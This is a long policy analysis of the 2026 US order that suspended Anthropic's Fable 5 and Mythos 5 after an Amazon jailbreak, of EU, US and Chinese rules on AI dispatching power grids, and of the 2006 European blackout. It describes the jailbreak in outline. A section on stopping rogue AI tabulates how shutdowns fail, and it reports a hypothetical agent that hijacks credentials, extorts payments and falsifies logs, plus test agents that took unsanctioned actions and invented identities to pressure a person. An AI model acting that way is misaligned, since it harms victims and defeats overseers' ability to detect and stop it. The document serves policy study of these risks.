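The two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out on 9 June. They shared the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was available to anyone and had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Before the launch, US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards. People close to Anthropic gave different accounts of the US government's position. One told Reuters that the government had approved the release, while another told Axios only that it had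 not objected. A formal approval would have left a record that settled the question.

### The order of 12 June

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials to warn them that it had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning it had got round the model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe.

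At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that immediately required it to get an individual licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement applied "until further notice", with criminal and civil penalties for breaking it, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

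### Why export controls fit a cloud service badly

Export controls are rules on sending goods and know-how abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them for items with both civilian and military uses. BIS can publish a rule for everyone, or it can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by private letter. It has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but the letter to Anthropic covered the whole world.

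The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Under a rule on "deemed exports", releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. One comes from a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. A worldwide ban goes much further than keeping the models from those services.

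The bigger difficulty is that nothing obviously leaves the country. A buyer of a chip receives the chip, but when an engineer in Lyon puts a question to Fable 5, the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the computers that host it, and only an answer comes back. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

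In the government's favor, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as technology. The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. If that works well enough, giving someone access to a model also gives them the technology.

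Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a considerable stretch. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it, so the mere possibility of extraction has not been enough to trigger the rule in the past. And Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, without naming any dangerous kind of answer.

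Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that officials used export controls because no other law could stop the release at once. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is suited to directing what companies make, and the United States has no recall power for AI software like the one it has for medicines. Export controls were available immediately, but they distinguish people by nationality, which is a poor guide to danger. On paper, the order let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but barred a French engineer protecting a hospital from using it.

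### How serious the flaw was

Officials explained the order in separate statements. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said publicly that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the warning.

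On that Friday afternoon, the case for stopping first and checking later was reasonable. Anthropic had said publicly in April how dangerous the underlying model could be. As late as 2 June, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards good enough for a general release, yet it made a general release a week later. Then a major investor, which stood to lose from the warning, reported a gap in the safeguards. Officials could not know within hours how serious the gap was, and a shutdown was easier to reverse than the theft of knowledge about flaws in a power company's software.

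Later evidence supports Anthropic's view that the weakness was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the faults. Anthropic later tested the technique on other models, and three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. If these results are right, the technique gave Chinese intelligence nothing it could not get from a Chinese model.

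Anthropic was judging its own product, but others came to similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. According to Christakis, the New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later thought the document misleading. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, though probably not all of them had seen the evidence.

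Another possible reason is that officials feared a China-linked group had got into Mythos and might copy it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes a report of this fear, but the report rested on one source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it.

Critics suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Officials denied singling Anthropic out and told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Two weeks later the government did ask OpenAI to limit a new release, which suggests that the worry about hacking was real. However, it only made a request of OpenAI, whereas its letter to Anthropic had threatened prosecution.

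### What review was possible

Anthropic could apply for a licence or negotiate, and its staff met officials almost daily. Nobody outside the administration had to examine the evidence before the order took effect, and few people inside it did. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". According to the New York Times, the National Security Agency took no part in the decision, although the president had chosen its director ten days earlier to judge how dangerous such models were.

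US allies had no part in the decision either. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, but Christakis criticises the US government for not even notifying its allies of the shutdown. The International Law Commission's draft articles would not have helped the allies much, because they cover what a state must do before it allows a hazardous activity, and this order stopped one.

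The only known court challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an American company that had been using Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented it. No court has decided whether using a cloud model is an export, so a future administration can try a similar order.

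### How access came back, and what Anthropic promised

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list held more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic described those it could now serve as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. For a few days, American utilities on the list could use the model for their defence, but French or Japanese utilities could not. Anthropic had drawn up the list of users in April, and the government approved it in June.

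The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after almost three weeks. Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what had changed. The company had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, at the cost of blocking more harmless requests for help with programming. It also made four commitments:

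- to give the government earlier access to new models that push forward abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and let them test the remedies;
- to supply staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

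Alongside these, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic would start countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. If officials and the company had shared such a scale on 12 June, they could at least have debated the severity of Amazon's technique using the same criteria. On Anthropic's evidence, the technique would have scored low on how much it added to what attackers could already do.

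Companies had less choice than the word "voluntary" implies. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that the risk of another shutdown would have been a concern during the sale. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they ignored the route in the executive order. A person familiar with the matter had already described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

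OpenAI reluctantly accepted limits on its own model. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks and said that such a process should not become the long-term default, Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block models and asked for a law to govern that power. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should have this power when outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. On 12 June the company complained about a secret letter and undisclosed evidence. It also warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can yet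 prevent all such jailbreaks. OpenAI, by contrast, doubted that the government should control early access for long.

### The European argument about a kill switch

Many European politicians concluded that Washington could cut off their countries' access to AI. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, called the episode a clear case of a "kill switch", a way for one government to turn off technology that other countries depend on. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said AI was infrastructure as essential as electricity and that others could switch it off. A European Commission spokesperson said the order showed again that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reports that the French research minister, Philippe Baptiste, warned that the order threatened work in mathematics and the advanced sciences.

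Christakis, who teaches at the University of Grenoble Alpes, criticised the order himself but disagrees that it was a switch aimed at Europe. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for all users, including Americans, and the shutdown then affected Americans as much as everyone else. The restriction on foreigners was a by-product of the only law that officials could use quickly.

That reading fits the first two weeks better than the last few days, when the government let American organisations back in first. For a grid company abroad, the government's motive matters mainly for judging how often this could happen again. If Washington meant to punish Europe, European companies could treat the next transatlantic quarrel as a warning. If it was reacting to a security scare, which is less sinister but harder to plan for, any foreign customer of any leading American developer could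 lose a model in an afternoon, even when relations were good.

The threat also harms the country that makes it. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, recalls in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American controls on satellites, encryption and chips pushed buyers towards other suppliers. That should make future administrations more careful, but the effect takes years, and an operator needs its system every day. Europe cannot easily do without the American models in the meantime, because they are among the best tools for finding flaws before attackers do. Christakis says that renouncing them would be counterproductive for European defenders.

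### What infrastructure operators lost

No infrastructure operator is documented to have lost a working control system because of the order. This is unsurprising because Fable 5 had been out for only three days, too short a time for a cautious utility to build it into anything important, and Glasswing partners were using Mythos models to look for flaws. Some partners may have lost up to two weeks of that search, or possibly more, and nobody has published an estimate of the harm caused by the delay.

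Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to trace every tool that might be calling Fable 5, including tools that adopt the newest version automatically, and to check whether a replacement needed fresh validation before they switched. This is a nuisance when the model runs an office assistant, but if it sends orders to power stations, operators could have to run the grid by hand until engineers have tested the substitute.

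If the balancing system in the earlier example had run on Fable 5 from the developer's computers, its operator would have had under five hours, on a Friday evening, between the arrival of a letter addressed to someone else and the loss of the model. The operator's government could only have complained in that time, and the neighbouring country on the same frequency might not have known that the system depended on an American model. A copy on the operator's own machines would probably have kept running, although the licence requirement would have cut off new versions.

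Access to the defensive tools still depends on the developer. On 30 June Anthropic was coordinating with the US government on which additional US and foreign partners could have Mythos 5. In October Anthropic replaced the Glasswing arrangement with three tiers of access, and security teams apply to the company to join one.

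## Who approves AI in a control room under EU, US and Chinese rules

Suppose a grid company wants an AI system to send dispatch orders to power stations, within limits that engineers have set, without a human dispatcher confirming them. Under the European Union's AI law and American reliability rules, no public body has to approve the system before it starts work, although several could step in later. In China, the state owns the grid company, regulates it and sets targets for the use of AI in energy, so any refusal would come from inside the state.

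### The European test for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems. A system can be classed as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes AI "safety components" in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry does not list payment networks.

An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in the EU AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the Act's text. A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely to optimise performance, improve efficiency or automate a service does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and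 safety.

A developer could describe the dispatch system as a way to cut fuel costs, which is performance optimisation. The classification then depends on what happens when the system fails. An AI that keeps too little power in reserve can black out a city, including its hospitals and water pumps, so the case for calling it high-risk is strong. The developer might answer that separate protection equipment disconnects overloaded lines regardless of the AI's commands, so a mistake would cost money but not lives. That argument is weak for a system that balances a whole grid but stronger for one that manages a few batteries. The Act sets no threshold in megawatts to separate the two cases.

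The developer is the first to judge whether a system falls under the European Union's high-risk rules. According to the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider, the AI Act's word for the developer, determines a system's intended purpose. Lawmakers changed the definition of a safety component because they thought the old one was unclear and might cover more systems than the risk justified. A developer who believes that a system on the Act's high-risk list poses no significant risk must write down why and register the system. Regulators can check the reasoning and fine anyone who misclassified a system to avoid the rules. But a developer who concludes that a system is not a safety component does not seem to have to register it, because it was never on the list.

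The European Commission published draft guidelines on these questions on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, but national regulators will probably treat them as a benchmark, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that, under the drafts, keeping a person involved would not take a system out of the high-risk class, and regulators would assess linked AI systems as a whole. The grid company therefore could not avoid the rules by dividing the work among a forecasting agent, a scheduling agent and an agent that sends the orders.

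Even so, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the infrastructure category "a narrow gateway". One example on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* help page is an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. That is clearly a safety device, whereas a dispatch system both keeps the grid stable and saves money. The drafts also came out before lawmakers adopted the final wording in July, so a developer planning a product in 2026 has reason to be unsure.

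### Developers assess themselves

If the dispatch system is high-risk, it must meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For infrastructure, the developer checks this itself, without an outside assessor. It confirms that its quality management system follows the Act, that its technical documents show the system meeting the requirements, and that its design process matches those documents. It then signs a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules.

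EU rules let developers of grid AI assess their own systems, whether or not the official technical standards exist. The rules are stricter for AI that identifies people by their faces, whose developers need an outside assessor unless they have fully applied those standards. The standards are late, which is one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. The Commission can extend outside assessment to infrastructure without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

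The best argument for letting developers assess their own systems is that few people understand both machine learning and grid balancing, and many of those who do work for developers or grid companies. An outside assessor who only read the developer's paperwork would add delay and a false sense of security. But the EU's AI Act leaves developers to make judgements in which they have a stake. It requires that the risk remaining after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable", and under this procedure the developer makes that judgement.

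The developer's assessment is also limited to risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or by giving technical information. It leaves out, for example, a weak power line to a neighbouring country, which the developer cannot repair but which may turn a local mistake into a blackout in both countries.

An update needs a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the developer did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements, or a change to the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the developer described in advance do not count. A careful developer can therefore clear a series of future versions at the start. This is convenient for security fixes, but nobody outside the company has to look at the version running two years later.

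The grid company can also legally become the developer. If it buys a general-purpose system to write reports and then lets that system dispatch power, the company takes on all of the developer's duties. The original developer must then supply documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A model company that does not want its product running power stations can use this exception to make the project much harder. This is one of the few real powers of refusal anyone outside the grid company has before the system starts.

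### What the grid company must do

The Act allows AI to dispatch without a person approving each order. Sharma and Pursiainen note that it does not prohibit fully automated operation, but requires that people be able to oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override it, and halt it "in a safe state" with a button or something similar. How much oversight the developer and operator must provide depends on the risk and on the system's autonomy. The Act normally requires two trained people to confirm each remote face recognition match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for a grid.

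A robot arm is safe once it stops moving, but a power grid is unsafe when nobody is balancing it, so a stop button protects people only if dispatchers or simpler automatic controls can take over within seconds. On a sensible reading, the Act requires the grid company to keep that ability, but it does not mention practice runs and makes backup plans optional for developers.

The company that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the developer's instructions, give trained staff the authority to oversee the system, monitor its performance and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people, it must suspend its use and tell the developer and the national authority. It must also report serious incidents, which include a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A blackout that ended by morning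 might not meet that description, but it would still count as a serious incident if it killed someone or seriously damaged property.

Lawmakers exempted infrastructure from several other duties. The grid company does not have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, although some other users of high-risk AI do. People affected by the system's decisions have no right to an explanation. The developer lists the system in a national register instead of the EU database. There are security reasons for this, but it means other governments cannot look the system up.

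Once the system is running, the national market surveillance authority can demand its documents and training data, and its source code if nothing else will show whether it complies. If the authority finds that a risky system breaks the rules, it can order the company concerned to fix, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days, and can ban the system if the company fails to act. It can also demand changes to a system that follows every rule but is still dangerous. The EU's AI Office supervises many systems whose model and application come from the same developer, but the 2026 amendments left those for critical infrastructure to national authorities.

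None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them for infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A system already in use by then stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A grid company that signs a contract in 2026 or 2027 can therefore give an AI system control under much lighter rules than one that waits. The exemption may not last long, because developers change their models so often, but the companies that benefit from it will decide whether a change is significant.

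### The United States: rules for the power company

US rules apply to the power company, whatever software it uses. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and enforces them. Selling AI to a power company does not by itself make the developer subject to either body.

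According to a legal briefing for power generators on Mondaq (2026), it is unsettled whether a company whose AI system breaks a reliability standard faces the same penalties as it would for a dispatcher's mistake. NERC can punish unintentional violations as well as deliberate ones, and it considers whether the company reported the violation itself, cooperated with investigators and had a compliance programme. The penalties give the company a strong reason to be careful, but they come only after a violation, and nothing in the process requires the company to show NERC the AI system before using it.

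A NERC standard requires certified people at the desks that run the grid in real time, so a company cannot replace all its dispatchers with AI. The certificate shows that a person knows how to run a grid, but the standard does not settle whether that person or the AI sends the orders. A company could therefore have fully qualified staff who do little except watch the AI.

NERC's cybersecurity standards come closer to controlling the AI itself. A company must record a baseline for each important computer system, including its operating system, installed software and open network ports, and must authorise changes to that baseline. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) points out that a vendor can update a model and change how an AI tool behaves without altering anything in the baseline. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the software in the control room may look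 the same after the update. Ampyx advises utilities on these matters and profits from finding such gaps, but this one is easy to see from what the baseline records. These updates matter most because they can change the advice or orders that reach the grid.

State utility commissions could fill some of the gaps in federal rules. They decide what many power companies may charge, and can refuse to let a company pass the cost of a bad purchase on to customers. As of August 2026, none had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, according to the Mondaq briefing. Only Arizona had opened a formal inquiry, asking electric, gas and water utilities how they used AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. In September, New York ordered an inventory of AI uses. Both measures gather information that a commission needs before it can restrict how companies use AI.

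Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires a company that lets AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A good policy would include a plan for shutting the system down and returning to manual control. But the company doesn't have to write the policy until after it has deployed the system, and no state agency has to approve the policy.

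President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told federal agencies to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A June 2026 order gives infrastructure companies a clearing house for cybersecurity warnings and better access to AI tools for defence. It helps them against attackers who use AI, which is a different problem from a company putting an AI system in charge of its own infrastructure.

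The most direct official advice on the grid company's request is the guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA published in December 2025, written with other American cyber agencies and those of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, which weighs against letting a system dispatch alone. The seven countries agreed quickly and in some detail on the conditions for using AI in industrial equipment, perhaps because the guidance is not legally binding. After an accident, though, a court might ask a grid company why it ignored the guidance.

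The Mondaq briefing suggests that injured people could sue the AI vendor over a defective product or the power company for careless oversight. They might also argue that AI control of a safety-critical system is so dangerous that the power company should pay without proof of fault. Standard insurance policies may exclude losses caused by AI, and a company may not dare to run the system without cover. Insurers could therefore become one of the few outside groups able to block a system in advance, by declining to cover it. But they are concerned with the claims they would have to pay, which may leave out most of the harm in another country.

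### China: the state as owner, regulator and buyer

State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, both owned by the central government, run most of China's electricity network. Their regulator, the National Energy Administration, reports to the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. In September 2025 the two agencies published a plan for AI in energy that aims to have at least five specialised large models in deep use by 2027 across industries such as power grids, electricity generation, coal, and oil and gas. Officials reviewing a grid company's request to use AI would therefore be judging a project that helped to meet their own target.

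The Chinese state can still refuse to approve AI in a control room, and its refusal carries more weight than anyone's in Europe or America. Under State Council regulations dating from 1993, dispatch centres form a hierarchy in which each must obey the one above it. A provincial centre that wanted to let AI dispatch power unaided would need its superiors to at least tolerate this, because they could overrule the system's orders at any time. The regulations also require duty staff to pass an examination and hold a certificate, much as NERC does.

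Technical rules also limit which AI systems a grid company can use. Regulations on power monitoring systems, in force since January 2025, require grid companies to separate the networks that control equipment from their office networks and the internet. A model running on a developer's cloud computers could hardly send orders across that barrier, so the grid company would need a copy on its own machines. Having its own copy would also protect the company from suddenly losing the model, as Fable 5's users did.

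Chinese security officials can also block a purchase. Since 2020, operators of critical information infrastructure have had to apply for a cybersecurity review before buying network products or services that may affect national security. Reviewers consider, among other things, whether politics, diplomacy or trade disputes could interrupt supply. European and American reliability rules do not require a grid company to consider, before buying an AI system, whether a foreign government could cut off access to it.

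China's best-known rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public and exempt companies that use the technology only internally. They would therefore do little to govern a dispatch system used inside a grid company.

An advantage of the Chinese arrangement is that a single chain of command can weigh the risk, approve the system and later stop it, without waiting for a lawsuit. Its weakness is that the people who approve, buy and operate the system all answer to the same superiors. Outsiders would probably never learn that officials had refused a request, or why they had granted one. The AI systems that Chinese grid companies have described publicly mostly give advice or control small resources such as car chargers. This could be because the regulator is cautious or because the technology is not ready, and the public record does not show which.

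### Stopping a system that its owner cannot control

In the simplest case, the grid company itself stops the AI by cutting the AI's connection to the power stations. It is harder to stop an AI that keeps running somewhere else when its owner wants it to stop or does not know what it is doing. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could swiftly and lawfully cut off such an AI's electricity, although people often say that the authorities could do so.

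Loss of control here means that human oversight fails to restrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. In cases of misuse or ordinary breakdown, by contrast, officials can order an owner to act. Cutting the power is the last of six escalating responses because it is the bluntest and most expensive.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it does, or nobody watches closely |
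| Cut its network access and passwords | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it, and a court order takes time |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet and data centre companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or fit badly |
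| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

In the worst emergencies officials might ignore the legal obstacles, so Colgan and colleagues chose a more modest example. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space in a data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new passwords for itself, extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees, and feeds its owner false logs. The model's original developer has a contract with the firm but cannot switch the agent off.

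Officials would first have to find the machines. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so an agent could be in any of a large number of small sites. Officials would also have to deal with backup generators and batteries, since data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on backup power. The legal basis for the order is also uncertain. If the companies involved will not cooperate, the realistic route is through the courts, and cutting grid power is at best a weak fallback.

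These obstacles would tend to appear together. A capable system could deceive the people who might order a shutdown, or tamper with the computers that would carry it out. Colgan and colleagues are describing a possible future, but parts of it have already appeared in tests. Ampyx cites an August 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The institute's staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no real-world harm, but a more deceptive system would try to avoid being discovered.

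The report concedes that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can copy itself to other machines faster than officials can issue an order. Its argument matters most for slower agents that somebody can locate. The June 2026 order took two models offline within hours, but only because Anthropic obeyed and could switch them off itself.

AI control of the grid would complicate the last resort against a rogue agent, which is for the utility to disconnect the data centre. In the imagined case, the utility's own orders go through an AI system. If the rogue agent had got into that system, or if both ran on the same model with the same fault, officials would be relying on a system they had reason to doubt. Disconnecting a large data centre also cuts demand suddenly, which raises the grid's frequency, and someone has to bring it back down. A utility that wants to keep this last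 resort should make sure its staff can disconnect a customer by hand.

Colgan and colleagues also argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how to carry out the decision. This applies to shared decisions as much as to decisions made by one party. Ten governments that agreed within an hour to stop the agent would still have to find the machines. Agreement would help with the last obstacle in the table, though, because a single government cannot cut the power to a data centre in another country.

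### What the neighbouring country can do

The EU rules give other states more opportunities to object than the US or Chinese rules do, but none of these opportunities arises in an ordinary deployment. If a national authority wants to let a high-risk system start work before the normal assessment is complete, for example to protect key infrastructure in an emergency, it must conclude that the system meets the requirements and inform the other member states. If any of them objects within 15 days, the Commission decides. Normally, no authority judges the system beforehand and other member states are not informed, so the emergency route is stricter in both respects.

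When one member state bans or restricts a system, the others have three months to object. If the Commission upholds the measure, all of them must restrict the system as well. The procedure exists to keep one country from closing its market without good reason. A country that fears its neighbour's AI has no corresponding right to ask the Commission to rule on a deployment the neighbour allows.

The neighbour has some less formal options. Any person or company, including the neighbour's grid company, may complain to the authority in the host state. National authorities may also propose joint investigations when a type of system seriously threatens people in more than one member state. Both options depend on the neighbour finding out about the system, which the national register does not help with, and both are likely to come after the system is in use.

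The United States shares much of its grid with Canada, and NERC's standards apply on both sides of the border. Canadian regulators and companies therefore take part in making the rules that every grid company must follow. But Ontario has no say when a company in New York or Michigan hands its dispatching to an AI system. The Chinese rules on dispatch, network separation and purchasing give foreign governments no role either.

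The affected state must therefore rely on general international law. Its best argument would be that the host state owed it notice and consultation under the International Law Commission's draft articles. Otherwise it depends on any agreement between the two countries' grid companies.

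## Europe's shared power grid

Europe's grid companies already had such an agreement in 2006, a contract that bound them to common security rules. Even so, on the evening of 4 November a German company switched off a power line, and about half an hour later more than 15 million European households lost power. AI had no part in this blackout or in the one that hit Spain and Portugal in 2025. Both concern how far a mistake in one country's grid can spread and what other countries can do about it.

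### The night of 4 November 2006

The companies belonged to an association called UCTE, whose network supplied about 450 million people in 23 countries. Its central rule, N-1, required the grid to survive losing any one line or power station without a cascade, in which each failure overloads something else. UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* describes how E.ON Netz, one of Germany's grid companies, broke that rule.

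In September a shipyard asked E.ON to disconnect a high-voltage line so that the ship Norwegian Pearl could travel down the river Ems to the North Sea in the early hours of 5 November. E.ON had done this several times before. It checked its own grid and told its neighbours, RWE in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, which checked theirs. The companies then agreed to limit Dutch imports from Germany during the outage.

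At about noon on 3 November the shipyard asked to bring the outage forward by three hours. E.ON provisionally agreed without doing a full N-1 calculation or telling its neighbours, and it left the change out of the forecast it sent to the other grid companies that evening. RWE and TenneT learned of the new time at 19:00 on 4 November, when trading rules no longer let them reduce the imports. They still consented at about 21:30 because each had found its own grid secure, although nobody had calculated whether E.ON's grid would be.

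| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:38–21:39 | E.ON switches off the line's two circuits. The power shifts to other lines, and E.ON receives warnings of high flows. |
| 21:41 | RWE tells E.ON that the safe limit on a line linking their two grids is 1,795 amperes. |
| 22:05–22:07 | The current on the linking line rises above that limit. |
| 22:08 | RWE telephones E.ON to ask for urgent action. |
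| 22:10:11 | E.ON changes the connections in a substation, expecting the current to fall by about 80 amperes. It rises by 67. |
| 22:10:13 | The linking line disconnects automatically, and other lines overload in turn. |
| 22:10:28 | The grid splits into three parts, with breaks as far away as Croatia and Hungary. |

RWE had set its end of the linking line to disconnect at 2,100 amperes, while E.ON's end allowed 3,000. E.ON's dispatchers did not take the lower figure into account. RWE said it had sent its settings in 2003, and it repeated them by telephone that evening.

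The western part of the grid, which stretched from the Netherlands to Portugal, suddenly lost 8,940 megawatts of imports. Its frequency fell from 50 to about 49 hertz in eight seconds, and automatic switches began cutting off customers to stop the fall. Customers using about 17,000 megawatts, nearly twice the lost imports, were cut off because many generators had also disconnected. Most of these generators were small wind farms and combined heat and power plants, which usually had to stay connected only down to 49.5 hertz. About 60% of the wind power running in the area disconnected.

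The wind farms are an example of many similar machines failing together, as AI systems built on one model might. Similar settings on small machines had mattered little when there were few of them, but by 2006 there were enough that the settings could make an emergency much worse.

How much power customers lost depended more on national emergency plans than on who had made the mistake. Portugal cut off 19% of its consumption and the Netherlands 3%. In the north-east, where there was too much power, wind farms reconnected automatically while dispatchers were trying to reduce output, so power stations in Poland and the Czech Republic had to generate less.

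The companies rejoined the three parts of the grid within 38 minutes, mostly without coordinating. Several attempts to reconnect failed, and most companies did not learn until the next day that the grid had split in three. Even so, the investigators concluded that coordination would have taken longer and could have caused further splits in the north-east. This gives states or companies that share decisions about what is allowed on a grid good reason to leave emergency action to the people in each control room.

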